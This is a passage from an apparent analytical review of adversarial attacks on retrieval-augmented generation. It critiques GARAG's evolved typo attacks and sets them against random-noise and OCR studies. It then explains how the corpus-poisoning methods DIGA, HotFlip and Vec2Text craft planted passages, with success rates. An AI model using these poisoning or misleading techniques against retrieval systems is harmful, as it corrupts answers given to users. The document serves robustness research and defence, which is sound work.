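The success rate also does not show which readers are most fragile. With DPR, it varies by only 1.3 points between readers, while EM varies by almost 25. The share of passages that made the correct answer less likely, regardless of retrieval, is even more misleading, because with DPR it ranks the five readers in exactly the opposite order to their losses. It was highest (92.0%) for Llama 2 13B, which kept the most exact matches, and lowest (80.7%) for Vicuna 7B, which lost the most. Small drops in probability were evidently common in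 Llama 2 but seldom large enough to change its answer.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cho and colleagues argued that larger models were not necessarily more robust, because success rates barely differed between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But the larger model was more accurate in all four comparisons, by 2.6 to 7.7 points. These results suggest some benefit from size, although two model families are too few to establish a trend and the questions may have differed.

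The lowest EM in the table, 53.5 for Vicuna 13B with Contriever, has no usable breakdown by question set because Cho and colleagues' detailed results give the same figures for this pairing and for Mistral 7B with Contriever. Those figures average to Mistral's results in the table above, so the Vicuna row must be the wrong one, though the 53.5 average may still be right.

### Different wording and wrong facts

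Most of Mistral's losses came from the form of its answers. With DPR, its exact-match score fell by 33.3 points, but 29.8 of those points came from replies that still contained a correct answer. When asked who goes to the Olympics in the television series *Make It or Break It*, Mistral replied "Kaylie goes to the Olympics", which fails the exact-match test even though "Kaylie" is one of the accepted answers. A person would probably be satisfied with this reply, but it might not work in a program that expects only a name.

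Llama 2 7B usually either matched the answer exactly or left it out entirely. With DPR, its exact match (EM) score fell by 22.9 points, and replies that still contained the correct answer accounted for only 4.2 of those points. Accuracy is therefore the better measure of factual errors across these readers, although it can be too lenient, since a reply that gives both the right year and a wrong one still counts as correct.

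The examples of factual errors show that reader models can miss an answer that is still legible. Asked who sang the first line of "We Are the World", Llama 2 7B answered "Michael Jackson". The passage lists the seven singers of the first verse, with their names intact, and then says that Jackson and Diana Ross complete the first chorus. One of the typing errors turned "opens with" into "pens with", damaging the phrase that introduces the correct names. In another case, Llama 2 7B confused an enzyme's regulatory site with its active site, although the passage says the two are physically distinct.

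Some wrong answers do not come from the passage. In one example from the earlier version of the paper, the correct answer was "Turkey", which appeared four times in the text, but the reader answered "Mashed potatoes", which never appeared. Cho and colleagues treat such replies as hallucinations.

In at least one example, however, the passage contained no evidence for the model to use. The question asks for the third largest state in the USA, and the accepted answers are California and Alaska. The passage mentions Californian cities and Alaska Natives but does not rank states by size, and Alaska is in fact the largest. Vicuna 7B's original answer counted as correct, but it must have come from a guess or from training, because the passage did not support it. After the attack, the model answered "Oregon", so the typing errors changed its answer without hiding any evidence for it. The paper does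 not report how many of the 1,000 examples are like this, and each one weakens the link between a lost point and a failure to read the passage.

### Comparison with other searches

Cho and colleagues compared GARAG with versions of itself that pursued only one objective and with three other methods. Deletion scoring ranks words by how much removing each one changes the target score, and gradient scoring ranks them using the model's gradients. Both then misspell the highest-ranked words. HotFlip also uses gradients but replaces whole words. All the results are for Natural Questions with Contriever and Llama 2 7B.

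| Method and target | More relevant than the original (%) | Correct answer less likely (%) | Both (%) | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARAG, both | 85.9 | 91.1 | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| GARAG, retriever | 96.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 94.4 |
| GARAG, reader | 33.2 | 100.0 | 33.2 | 85.2 |
| Deletion scoring, retriever | 94.8 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 89.2 |
| Deletion scoring, reader | 16.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 90.4 |
| Gradient scoring, retriever | 26.5 | 75.0 | 4.6 | 93.2 |
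| Gradient scoring, reader | 4.9 | 96.2 | 17.8 | 97.2 |
| HotFlip, retriever | 100.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 59.6 |
| HotFlip, reader | 6.1 | 99.9 | 6.1 | 94.9 |

The single-objective versions of GARAG give the best evidence for scoring both the retriever and the reader. Errors chosen only to raise relevance rarely made the correct answer less likely, and errors chosen only to mislead the reader usually lowered relevance. With both objectives, GARAG was somewhat less successful on each but met both at once more than twice as often as either single-objective version.

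The evidence that evolution itself helps is weaker. Cho and colleagues' claim that GARAG clearly beats the other methods even when it attacks a single component holds for the reader but not for the retriever. Against the reader, GARAG and deletion scoring both lowered the correct answer's probability every time, but GARAG met the joint condition about twice as often. Against the retriever, GARAG was slightly better at raising relevance, but deletion scoring had three times its joint success rate and lowered EM more.

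None of the other methods used both objectives, so the table is a more direct comparison of two objectives with one than of a genetic algorithm with another kind of search. In the earlier version of the paper, Cho and colleagues found that removing crossover and mutation lowered the success rate, and that removing selection reduced the share of passages that outscored their originals. These results suggest that GARAG needs its search steps, but they don't show that a simpler search over both objectives would do worse.

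The two rows for gradient scoring contain an error. The attack on the reader has a joint success rate of 17.8%, although only 4.9% of its passages met the retrieval condition. The attack on the retriever has a joint rate of 4.6% but lowers EM by 6.8 points, which should be impossible when every failed attack leaves the original passage in place. Swapping the two joint rates resolves both contradictions, so the table probably lists them in the wrong rows.

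HotFlip did the most damage in the comparison. When it targeted the retriever, EM fell to 59.6, compared with 70.1 for GARAG, and its joint success rate was slightly higher. Cho and colleagues attribute this to its use of gradients, which GARAG does not use. But this version of HotFlip used gradients from the retriever and nothing from the reader, whereas GARAG needs the reader's probability for the correct answer. An attacker who knows that a service uses a public retriever could therefore find HotFlip easier to apply. The two attacks also alter the passage to different degrees, because HotFlip's word replacements can remove information that a typing error would leave legible.

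### The number and type of errors

Cho and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in a passage from none to 90% and found that lower shares did more harm than higher ones. They suggest that retrievers give low scores to passages with many errors because they are trained on clean text, while readers perform worse with even a few errors. The attack's success rate against the reader stayed high throughout, and the joint success rate rose and fell with the success rate against the retriever.

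The scoring rule exaggerates this pattern. A heavily misspelled passage that loses relevance counts as a failed attack, so the reader receives the clean original and EM recovers. The result shows that a moderate number of errors is best for meeting both conditions at once. Testing whether a reader copes better with a badly misspelled passage than with a lightly misspelled one would require giving it both, regardless of their retrieval scores. Because GARAG selects the errors, the result also doesn't establish whether ordinary typing errors do similar harm.

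Cho and colleagues compared types of error by running GARAG's search with each of its four operations alone and with three types it does not normally use.

| Type of error | Success rate | EM |
|---|---|---|
| All four operations | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| Natural typos | 78.8 | 75.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| Truncation | 79.4 | 71.4 |
| Inner shuffle | 71.4 | 78.0 |
| Added punctuation | 86.7 | 68.9 |
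| Similar-sounding spellings | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| Similar-looking characters | 68.8 | 72.5 |

The GARAG paper concludes that mixing the four operations consistently outperformed using any one alone. The EM scores support this, although the mixture's lead over keyboard typos is only 1.1 points, less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a score of this size from 1,000 cases. On joint success rate, however, natural typos and truncation each did better alone than the mixture.

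The two measures also diverge for added punctuation, where the attack puts up to three identical marks at the beginning or end of a word. Its success rate was 9.2 points higher than the standard mixture's, but it lowered EM by only 1.2 points more. Similar-looking characters had a success rate 8.7 points below the mixture's, yet their effect on EM was within 2.4 points of the mixture's. An operator who used success rates to decide which errors to guard against would overestimate the difference in how much these two types lower EM.

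### Questions in different words

Users may word a question differently from the version used in the search, so Cho and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the questions after the search finished.

| Question | EM without the attack | EM with the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Paraphrased | 79.1 | 75.1 | 44.1 |

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the attack became less effective, but they read the result as evidence that GARAG's passages are robust, because the passages still lowered performance. Once the question had been paraphrased, the altered passages lowered performance by only 4 points, from 79.1 to 75.1, compared with 29.9 points for the original wording. Paraphrasing alone lowered it by 20.9 points, about five times as much as the attack added.

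Part of the reduction comes from the lower success rate, but the remaining successes also did less damage. If 39% of them had still changed the answer, they would have lowered accuracy by about 13 points on the questions that the reader otherwise answered exactly. Much of the attack's effect seems to depend on the exact wording used in the search. An attacker who has to guess that wording would do much less harm than the headline results suggest, at least with this retriever and reader.

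The drop in score after paraphrasing also needs cautious interpretation, because Cho and colleagues had selected questions that the reader answered exactly in their original wording. Rewording could therefore only lower the score, and a correct reply in a slightly different form would count as a loss. *Out of Style* (2025) gives evidence that does not depend on this selection. It tested nine newer open readers, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Natural Questions with Contriever as the retriever. They scored between 43 and 53% on the original questions, and changing the questions' formality lowered their scores by about 11 to 16%. Rewording may also have changed which passages the retriever returned, whereas GARAG's test kept the passage fixed. Later models were thus still sensitive to question wording, but the size of the effect is not directly comparable with Cho and colleagues' 20.9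 points.

### Ranking in the full corpus

Because the relevance ratio compares a passage only with its own original, Cho and colleagues also inserted the altered passages into the corpus and measured the retriever's rankings. Their main measure, mean average precision over the first 100 results for each question, is highest when the relevant passages are at the top of the list.

| Question set | DPR, before and after | Contriever, before and after |
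|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.417 → 0.356 | 0.248 → 0.219 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 → 0.471 | 0.337 → 0.298 |
| SQuAD | 0.321 → 0.279 | 0.267 → 0.223 |

The attack lowered every score by 11 to 17% of its original value. This confirms that the altered passages disturb real rankings, but it does not show how many reached the top five or ten, where a reader would see them. The altered passages still contain the correct answer. If the measure counted them as irrelevant, an altered copy ranked above its original would lower the score even when a reader could answer from it.

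Cho and colleagues infer from these results that better retrievers tend to be more robust to typing errors, since DPR ranked passages better than Contriever both before and after the attack. The size of the losses does not support this, because DPR lost more than Contriever on Natural Questions and TriviaQA and only slightly less on SQuAD. The search results support it better, since fewer altered passages outscored their originals with DPR than with Contriever, for every reader. But a comparison of only two retrievers, which also differ in their training, cannot establish a general relationship.

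The SQuAD figures are harder to interpret because the altered passages for that question set may have come from searches against Llama 2 13B. Cho and colleagues present the whole comparison as a test with Llama 2 7B, but the attack success rates printed beside the SQuAD scores match those for the 13B model.

### GPT-3.5 and newer readers

The only closed reader that Cho and colleagues attacked was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on Natural Questions. With DPR, the success rate was 50.0% and EM fell 11.8 points to 88.2. With Contriever, the success rate was 60.3% and EM fell 16.4 points to 83.6. Llama 2 13B, the open reader with the smallest losses on the same question set, lost 17.2 points with DPR and 21.3 with Contriever.

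GPT-3.5 was therefore more robust, but about a quarter of the successful attacks still changed its answer enough to break an exact match, compared with 39% for Llama 2 7B with Contriever. Cho and colleagues give no accuracy figures for GPT-3.5, so some of its lost matches may be harmless changes in wording, as most of Mistral's were.

Newer readers have been tested in different ways. *RAGStress* (2026) tests five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, on passages with four types of corruption, one of which is numeric typos. It uses multiple-choice questions, gives the reader five passages, and applies corruption at three set levels of severity, whereas GARAG's search would adapt the errors to each reader. Its results therefore cannot replace running that search against the same models.

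### A grammar checker as a filter

Cho and colleagues considered two defences. They rejected training the reader on altered passages because models with more than a billion parameters are expensive to train. The retrievers, DPR and Contriever, are much smaller, so this objection does not apply to them, and training them to give misspelled passages lower scores could also make the attack harder.

The defence tested in the paper was a grammar checker, a neural model that classifies a text as correct or incorrect. It marked about half of the original passages as incorrect, and about three quarters of the altered passages with a low share of errors. If one passage in a hundred had been lightly altered and a filter removed every passage marked incorrect, only about 1.5% of those removed would be adversarial.

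The test shows that this checker is a poor filter, but it doesn't cover a more obvious use of language tools, which is to correct misspelled words before indexing a passage and keep the passage in the corpus. To repair an error such as "pens with", the corrector would have to use the context, because "pens" is a correctly spelled word. Cho and colleagues raise the same choice between discarding a damaged passage and using what it still contains, but their experiments only measure how badly the checker separates damaged passages from clean ones.

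## Errors found by search compared with errors that occur by chance

Cho and colleagues' subtitle describes GARAG as "simulating documents in the wild". People do make these kinds of errors, but the search selected the combination in each final passage because it misled a particular reader model. The attack shows that harmful combinations of typing errors exist. Whether ordinary typing errors endanger deployed systems also depends on how often such combinations occur by chance.

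### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Let S be the set of altered versions of a passage that the rules allow, such as all versions with errors in 20% of the words. Let F(d′) be 1 if the reader answers wrongly from version d′, and 0 if it answers correctly. The worst-case failure on this passage is

max F(d′) over all d′ in S,

which is 1 if even a single version misleads the reader. The average-case failure is

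p = Σ P(d′) F(d′),

where P(d′) is the probability that version d′ arises in practice. The worst case matters when someone chooses the errors, and the average matters when nobody does.

The value of p depends on the source of the errors, since typing and scanning damage text differently. Researchers estimate p by drawing altered versions at random and counting failures. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), for example, adds keyboard errors to 10% or 25% of the words in each question and draws five versions of every question. If a search finds a harmful version, the maximum is 1, but p could still be almost any value above zero. If the search finds none, the maximum may still be 1, because the search has covered only a tiny part of S.

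### Why a search finds rare errors

Suppose a share p of the random versions of a passage would mislead the reader. The chance that N independent draws include at least one misleading version is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses 275 and 525 draws, the low and high ends of the range for a full GARAG run.

| Harmful versions | Chance that one random version is harmful | At least one in 275 draws | At least one in 525 draws |
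|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 24% | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

In the first row, a user who encounters one misspelled passage has a 1% chance of being harmed, but an attacker who can try 525 versions almost always succeeds.

The formula assumes that draws are independent and that each has the same chance of being harmful. GARAG's candidates are not independent, because children inherit errors from their parents. Inheritance helps the attacker when fitness scores lead towards harmful versions, and hurts the attacker when the population fills with near-copies that all fail for the same reason. The share of harmful versions also varies from passage to passage.

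Because of that variation, the risk for users can't be calculated from a search's success rate. In the setting that Cho and colleagues studied most, GARAG eliminated about 30% of Llama 2 7B's exact matches. A blind search with 525 independent draws per passage would produce the same loss if about one in 1,500 versions of every passage were harmful. It would also do so if three passages in ten failed with almost any errors and the other seven never failed. The risk from a randomly misspelled passage would be about 0.07% in the first case and 30% in the second.

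Even the lower figure does not protect against an attacker, who can discard failed versions in private and needs only one that works. Rare failures also add up without an attacker. If a service's reader received a million misspelled passages a day, a rate of one in 1,500 would mean about 670 wrong answers a day. The operator would still want to know the rate, because the same reader may make many more errors on a million clean passages.

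### The missing control

An experiment could use the same passages, reader and share of misspelled words as GARAG, but place the errors at random. It would give the reader every altered passage, whatever its relevance score. Subtracting the resulting drop in performance from the drop under GARAG would show how much of the damage depends on the search.

Cho and colleagues could have run this control with little extra work. For each pairing of retriever and reader, the initial populations for the 1,000 cases already contain 25,000 passages with random errors in 20% of their words, so the control needs only the readers' replies to those passages. The paper's comparisons do not include this average, because every method compared selects its errors to change a score.

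Even this control would probably overstate the risk in a well-edited corpus, where far fewer than one word in five contains an error. *Question Answering for Complex Electronic Health Records Database using Unified Encoder-Decoder Architecture* (2021) cites an estimate of 10 to 15% spelling errors in search-engine queries, which people type quickly and seldom correct.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, ran an experiment close to the missing control. They gave each reader a context containing a passage that supports the correct answer, added several kinds of noise, and had the reader choose between the correct answer, two false ones and "Uncertain". One kind of noise was spelling errors, which a program generated without any search. The table gives average accuracy over seven question sets.

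| Context | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage only | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| With spelling errors | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| With meaningless strings of words | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| With false passages | 45.6% | 34.0% |

Spelling errors lowered each reader's accuracy by about 2.6 points, while false passages lowered it by 41 and 52.5 points. Most of the loss from spelling errors came from StrategyQA, whose questions leave some reasoning steps unstated. Accuracy fell by 9.8 and 12.4 points on that set, compared with a simple average of only about one point across the other six. Strings of random words raised accuracy by 3.3 and 1.7 points, so an effect of two or three points in this test does not necessarily mean that the reader has lost information.

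These figures are not directly comparable with GARAG's. The readers are newer, the errors come from a different generator, and multiple choice makes the task easier, since a reader can match a misspelled name to a correctly spelled option. The figures still make it unlikely that GARAG's losses are typical of random misspelling. Random errors can do more damage when they appear in the instructions. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) reports that such errors severely affected the models it tested.

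### Errors from scanning

Many organisations build a corpus from scanned pages and PDF files using optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of text into characters. OCR errors are not adversarial, but they can affect the whole corpus. They can also damage the answer itself, which GARAG always leaves intact.

In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of OCR errors with 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks, and 8,498 questions about them. They compared corpora produced by OCR with a version corrected by human annotators. They scored replies by F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer, and averaged the scores over two retrievers and two readers with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

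The complete system scored 36.1 with the corrected text and 31.1 with the best OCR software, a loss of 14%. Much of this loss comes from garbled tables, formulas and charts rather than spelling errors. On questions about charts, the score fell from 32.9 to 22.9 even with the software that handled them best. Questions about plain text are closer to the situation that GARAG simulates, and on these the score fell from 45.0 to 41.4, or 8%, with the best software.

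Zhang and colleagues also tested worse scans by distorting page images until an annotator could not tell them from naturally damaged ones, then running three OCR systems on them. When errors affected the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, performance fell by nearly half for most retrievers and readers. A larger reader helped a little under such severe damage. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 with the 72-billion version raised the share of questions answered correctly despite OCR errors in their evidence by 3.5 percentage points.

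This is better evidence than GARAG's that documents "in the wild" can harm a RAG system, because nobody selected the errors for their effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues criticise GARAG for using only synthetic errors in plain text. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) cites two further studies in which OCR errors reduced accuracy, one in retrieval and one in multilingual question answering. However, the danger is greatest for badly scanned collections and may be small for web pages that people typed.

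Random synthetic errors can be a poor guide to natural ones. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) compares the real output of handwriting-recognition software on Greek papyri with copies that contain the same number of synthetic errors. An exact search for lines of text scored 0.72 out of 1 on the real output and 0.53 on the synthetic copies. One possible reason is that real errors cluster in hard-to-read places and leave more lines intact. The test used ancient Greek and did not involve a language model answering questions, so the size of the gap may not carry over to RAG. Still, the result suggests that the missing control should include natural errors as well as random ones.

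### Unsearched changes to questions and documents

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whole RAG systems with unoptimised changes to questions and documents. Their benchmark contains 48,322 questions about more than 400 financial, economic and policy documents, and they used 6,000 of the questions to test nine readers. They altered questions with character errors, word-level changes such as typos and synonyms, different grammar, and irrelevant additions. They altered documents by deleting the answer or by translating the text into another language and back. A separate test used passages returned by three real retrievers.

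Each robustness score is the share of altered cases that the reader handled correctly. If a document lacks the answer and the reader cannot supply it from training, the correct response is that the information is missing. The table shows six of the nine readers.

| Reader | Altered questions | Altered documents | Real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 |
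| Qwen3 32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that documents are consistently the weakest point. All nine readers scored lower with altered documents than with altered questions, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored even lower with real retrieval. Larger models did not always score higher, since Qwen3 32B scored below the 14B model with altered documents.

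The low document scores are weak evidence about typing errors, because none of the document changes introduces any. Deleting the answer tests whether a reader recognises that information is missing, which is a different skill from reading damaged text. The scoring also conflicts with Zeng and colleagues' instructions to readers, which were to answer strictly from the passages and to reply "no such info" when these did not help. If a reader could answer a question without any passage, only that answer was scored as correct after the deletion, so a reader that followed the instructions lost the point.

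The question scores cover typing errors, but they count every wrong answer, including any the reader would have given to the original wording, so GPT-4.1's score of 0.645 does not mean that the changes made 35% of its answers wrong. Among the changes to questions, word-level changes did the most harm.

### The same retrievers under random and searched changes

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on eight retrievers. Six use large language models as encoders, and the other two, Contriever and BGE-M3, use smaller encoders of an older design.

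The random test measured the relative fall in nDCG@10, a score for the quality of the first ten results, when one word in each question was misspelled. The search-based test used HotFlip to create 50 adversarial passages of 50 tokens each, which were added to corpora of millions of documents. An attack succeeded if at least one of these passages appeared in the top 20 results for a question that the search had not used. The table compares seven of the retrievers on two question sets.

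| Retriever | Loss from one misspelled word, MS MARCO | Poisoning success, MS MARCO | Poisoning success, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | about 42% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | about 17% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | about 27% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | about 27% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Linq | 6–12% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6–12% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 6–12% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On MS MARCO, the retrievers whose performance fell most under random misspelling were also the easiest to poison. But the random test would have predicted vulnerability to poisoning poorly on HotpotQA, where Linq was more than three times as vulnerable as DIVER. Misspelled questions would also not reveal why Contriever failed almost completely. Li and colleagues link this failure to its use of the dot product, which lets an adversarial passage gain relevance by having a very long vector, whereas the other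 retrievers use cosine similarity.

The misspelling figures probably overstate what the same error would do in a document. Questions in MS MARCO average six words, so one misspelling damages about a sixth of the text, while a 100-word passage has many other words that indicate its subject. Synonyms lowered the stronger retrievers' scores more than misspellings did. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced MS MARCO scores by 22 to 27% across all eight models, while a misspelling reduced those of Linq, Qwen3 and GTE by 6 to 12%. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss from misspelling on Natural Questions fell from 17.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1% with 8 billion.

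Li and colleagues then tested the passages that HotFlip had fitted to each retriever on every other retriever. The success rate was below 1% for every pair, even when Contriever was the target. Each search had evidently exploited peculiarities of a single model, so these passages are weak evidence of what would mislead retrievers in general. Li and colleagues caution that an attacker who first trains a faithful copy of the target might do much better.

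## Attacks that evolve text to change what is retrieved: DIGA, DeRAG and AIP

Li and colleagues needed the retrievers' gradients to make passages that would rank highly for questions not used in the search. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Cheng Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIGA (Dynamic Importance-Guided Genetic Algorithm), which has the same goal but needs only the retriever's vectors.

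DeRAG and AIP, two other attacks from 2025, also evolve text to change which passages the retriever returns. They mainly alter the user's input, which requires a different kind of access from adding or editing a passage.

| Attack | Text that evolves | What the attacker must control | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGA | A planted passage | Additions to the corpus | A planted passage ranks in the top k |
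| DeRAG | Up to about five tokens added to a question | The question | A chosen irrelevant passage ranks in the top k |
| AIP | A shared instruction and five planted documents | The instruction and additions to the corpus | The reader gives the attacker's answer |

The success rates of the three attacks are not comparable, because a passage can reach the top k without changing the answer.

### One target for many questions

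An attacker who does not know what users will ask can still collect a sample of likely questions, q₁ to qₙ. DIGA looks for a passage a with the highest average score over this sample:

(1/n) Σ E_Q(qᵢ) · E_D(a) = c · E_D(a), where c = (1/n) Σ E_Q(qᵢ).

The vector c is the average, or centroid, of the question vectors. Because the dot product is linear, a passage's score against c equals the average of its scores against all the questions. The search computes c once, then needs only one encoding and one comparison per candidate, regardless of how many questions are in the sample.

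A single centroid represents a varied set of questions poorly, so to plant k passages, DIGA uses k-means clustering to divide the question vectors into k groups and fits one passage to each group's centroid. This procedure comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which gave corpus poisoning its name and used gradients to search for passages. In its experiments, retrievers trained on labelled pairs, such as DPR, were harder to attack, but the success rate still exceeded 50% with up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus.

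A passage with a high average score may still not be retrieved. Suppose a passage needs a score of 0.80 to reach the top 20 for each of two questions. A passage that scores 0.75 on both reaches the top 20 for neither. One that scores 0.85 and 0.45 reaches the top 20 for one question, but its average is only 0.65, so the search would rank it below the first passage. Clustering reduces this problem because a passage tends to get similar scores on questions in the same cluster.

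DIGA's fitness function is the cosine similarity between the passage's vector and the centroid, but the experiments rank passages by dot product. The two measures order candidates identically only if all passage vectors have the same length. With a retriever such as Contriever, a long vector can raise a passage's score, and DIGA's fitness function would not measure that advantage.

### Why a list of words is enough

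DIGA relies on two properties of retrievers. First, they are insensitive to word order. When Cheng Wang and colleagues rearranged the tokens of a sentence, in one case reversing them, its cosine similarity hardly changed. Second, a few tokens account for most of the similarity. Removing "animal" or "fastest" from "Which animal is the fastest?" lowered the similarity substantially, while removing "is" or "the" had little effect.

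When different orders of the same tokens give nearly the same vector, the search space is much smaller. Fifty different tokens have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, but the search needs to try only one. It can also cut and join passages anywhere, because there is no grammar to preserve.

The second property helps the search choose tokens. An attacker could measure each token's influence by deleting it and encoding the text again, but this takes 50 extra encodings for a passage of 50 tokens. DIGA instead uses TF-IDF, a standard score that requires only counting words. TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in a text by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 10,000 documents, the logarithm is 6.9 for a word found in 10 documents and 0.7 for a word found in 5,000.

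Cheng Wang and colleagues report that TF-IDF agrees well with the deletion test. But TF-IDF doesn't measure whether a rare word is relevant to the questions, so "fastest" and an equally rare chemical term could get the same score. The fitness function has to separate them. The attacker also needs text from the corpus, or similar text, to get word counts.

Another experiment suggests that retrievers tolerate a lot of damage to a text. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025), a baseline that randomly replaced 30% of a document's tokens had the highest attack success rate when its documents were transferred to other retrievers. The researchers did not consider it an effective attack because the other 70% of the text was unchanged.

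### How DIGA builds a new generation

DIGA starts with 100 passages of randomly drawn tokens, favoring tokens with higher TF-IDF scores. In each of 200 generations, it copies the ten fittest passages unchanged into the next population (elitism) and fills the other 90 places with children.

DIGA chooses parents by softmax selection, so a passage's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its fitness. The fitness scores are cosine similarities, which lie close together, so this favours the better passages only slightly. A passage with a fitness of 0.70 is only exp(0.70 − 0.60) ≈ 1.11 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.60. The published settings include no factor that would widen this gap. Unless the code rescales the scores, the algorithm makes progress mainly by preserving the ten best passages.

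Single-point crossover cuts two parents at the same random position and swaps their tails. If the parents are ABCDEF and UVWXYZ and the cut falls after the second token, the children are ABWXYZ and UVCDEF. The parents here are lists of words, so the swap doesn't break sentences as it usually would in ordinary prose. The crossover rate is 0.75.

Mutation then replaces tokens, and the less important a token is, the more likely it is to go:

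P(replace) = min((C − s)τ/Z + γ, 1)

Here, s is the token's importance score, C is the highest token score, and Z is the average of C − s over the passage's tokens. The baseline rate γ gives even the most important token some chance of replacement, and τ controls how strongly the probability depends on importance.

For a passage of three tokens with scores of 5, 4 and 1, C is 5, the differences C − s are 0, 1 and 4, and Z is 5/3. With τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the second token's probability is 1 × 0.2 / (5/3) + 0.05 = 0.17. The last column of the table uses the same γ but τ = 1.05, the value in the published experiments.

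| Token's score | C − s | Replacement probability, τ = 0.2 | Replacement probability, τ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.53 | 1 |

Before the cap at 1, the average replacement probability over a passage is always τ + γ, because Z divides out the average difference. This average is 0.25 in the first setting and 1.10 in the published one. At the published setting, any token whose score falls short of the maximum by at least about 90% of the average shortfall is always replaced. Mutation then replaces much of each child and leaves mainly its highest-scoring tokens, which makes the ten protected passages even more important.

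"Dynamic" in DIGA's name refers to mutation adjusting to token importance. Under this formula, the average mutation rate before the cap does not fall as the population improves; only the choice of tokens to replace changes. This may be why DIGA needs a second stage. The importance-guided search produces 40 of the passage's 50 tokens, and a plain genetic algorithm then makes smaller adjustments using the remaining ten.

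DIGA's first stage encodes 100 + 200 × 90 = 18,100 passages for each passage the attacker plants, or about 905,000 to plant 50. That is far more than GARAG's maximum of 525, but DIGA never runs the reader. Its search would be feasible against a retriever the attacker can run locally, or an embedding service that sells vectors. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's answers could not use it directly.

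### Two other ways to reach the centroid

Cheng Wang and colleagues compared DIGA with the gradient-guided HotFlip and with Vec2Text. Morris and colleagues published Vec2Text in 2023 as a method for recovering a text from its vector. Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon (2024) examined its use as an attack in *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?*

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes the two trained models in Vec2Text. The first guesses a text from the target vector. The second improves the guess using the guess itself, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors. The process repeats until the cosine similarity between the vectors stops improving. For corpus poisoning, the attacker supplies the centroid of a cluster of questions as the target, so the process searches for a text with that vector.

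There may be no real text whose vector is the centroid, so Vec2Text is working outside the task it was trained for. The version in the comparison was also trained on 5 million 32-token passages from Natural Questions, whereas the attacks used 50-token passages and three of the four question sets came from other sources. Vec2Text needs no gradients from the retriever when it generates text, but someone must first train its two models on that retriever's vectors.

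### Success rates

The main experiment used GTR-base, a retriever from 2022, and four question sets. For three of the sets, the researchers fitted passages to training questions and tested them on different ones. SciDocs has no training set, so its figures come from the same questions the search used. ASR@20 is the percentage of questions for which at least one planted passage appears in the top 20.

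| Question set (documents in corpus) | Planted passages | DIGA | Vec2Text | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (3,600) | 1 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 58.8 |
| | 10 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 68.1 |
| | 50 | 44.3 | 38.7 | 71.2 |
| SciDocs (25,000) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| | 10 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| | 50 | 20.3 | 26.5 | 14.3 |
| FiQA (57,000) | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| | 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| | 50 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
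| Natural Questions (2.68 million) | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| | 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| | 50 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 |

With one passage on NFCorpus, HotFlip reached the top 20 for more than five times as many questions as DIGA. DIGA's search therefore missed much better passages. With 50 passages the gap was smaller, and on SciDocs both black-box methods did better than HotFlip.

HotFlip could probably have done even better, because Cheng Wang and colleagues saved time by running it for 500 steps instead of the usual 5,000 and considering 50 replacement tokens at a time instead of 100. Even so, it took 6.5 to 9.3 times as long as DIGA and used 6.0 to 10.5 times as much GPU memory. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that a gradient attack can outperform HotFlip by comparing replacements at every position in the passage instead of at one randomly chosen position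 at a time.

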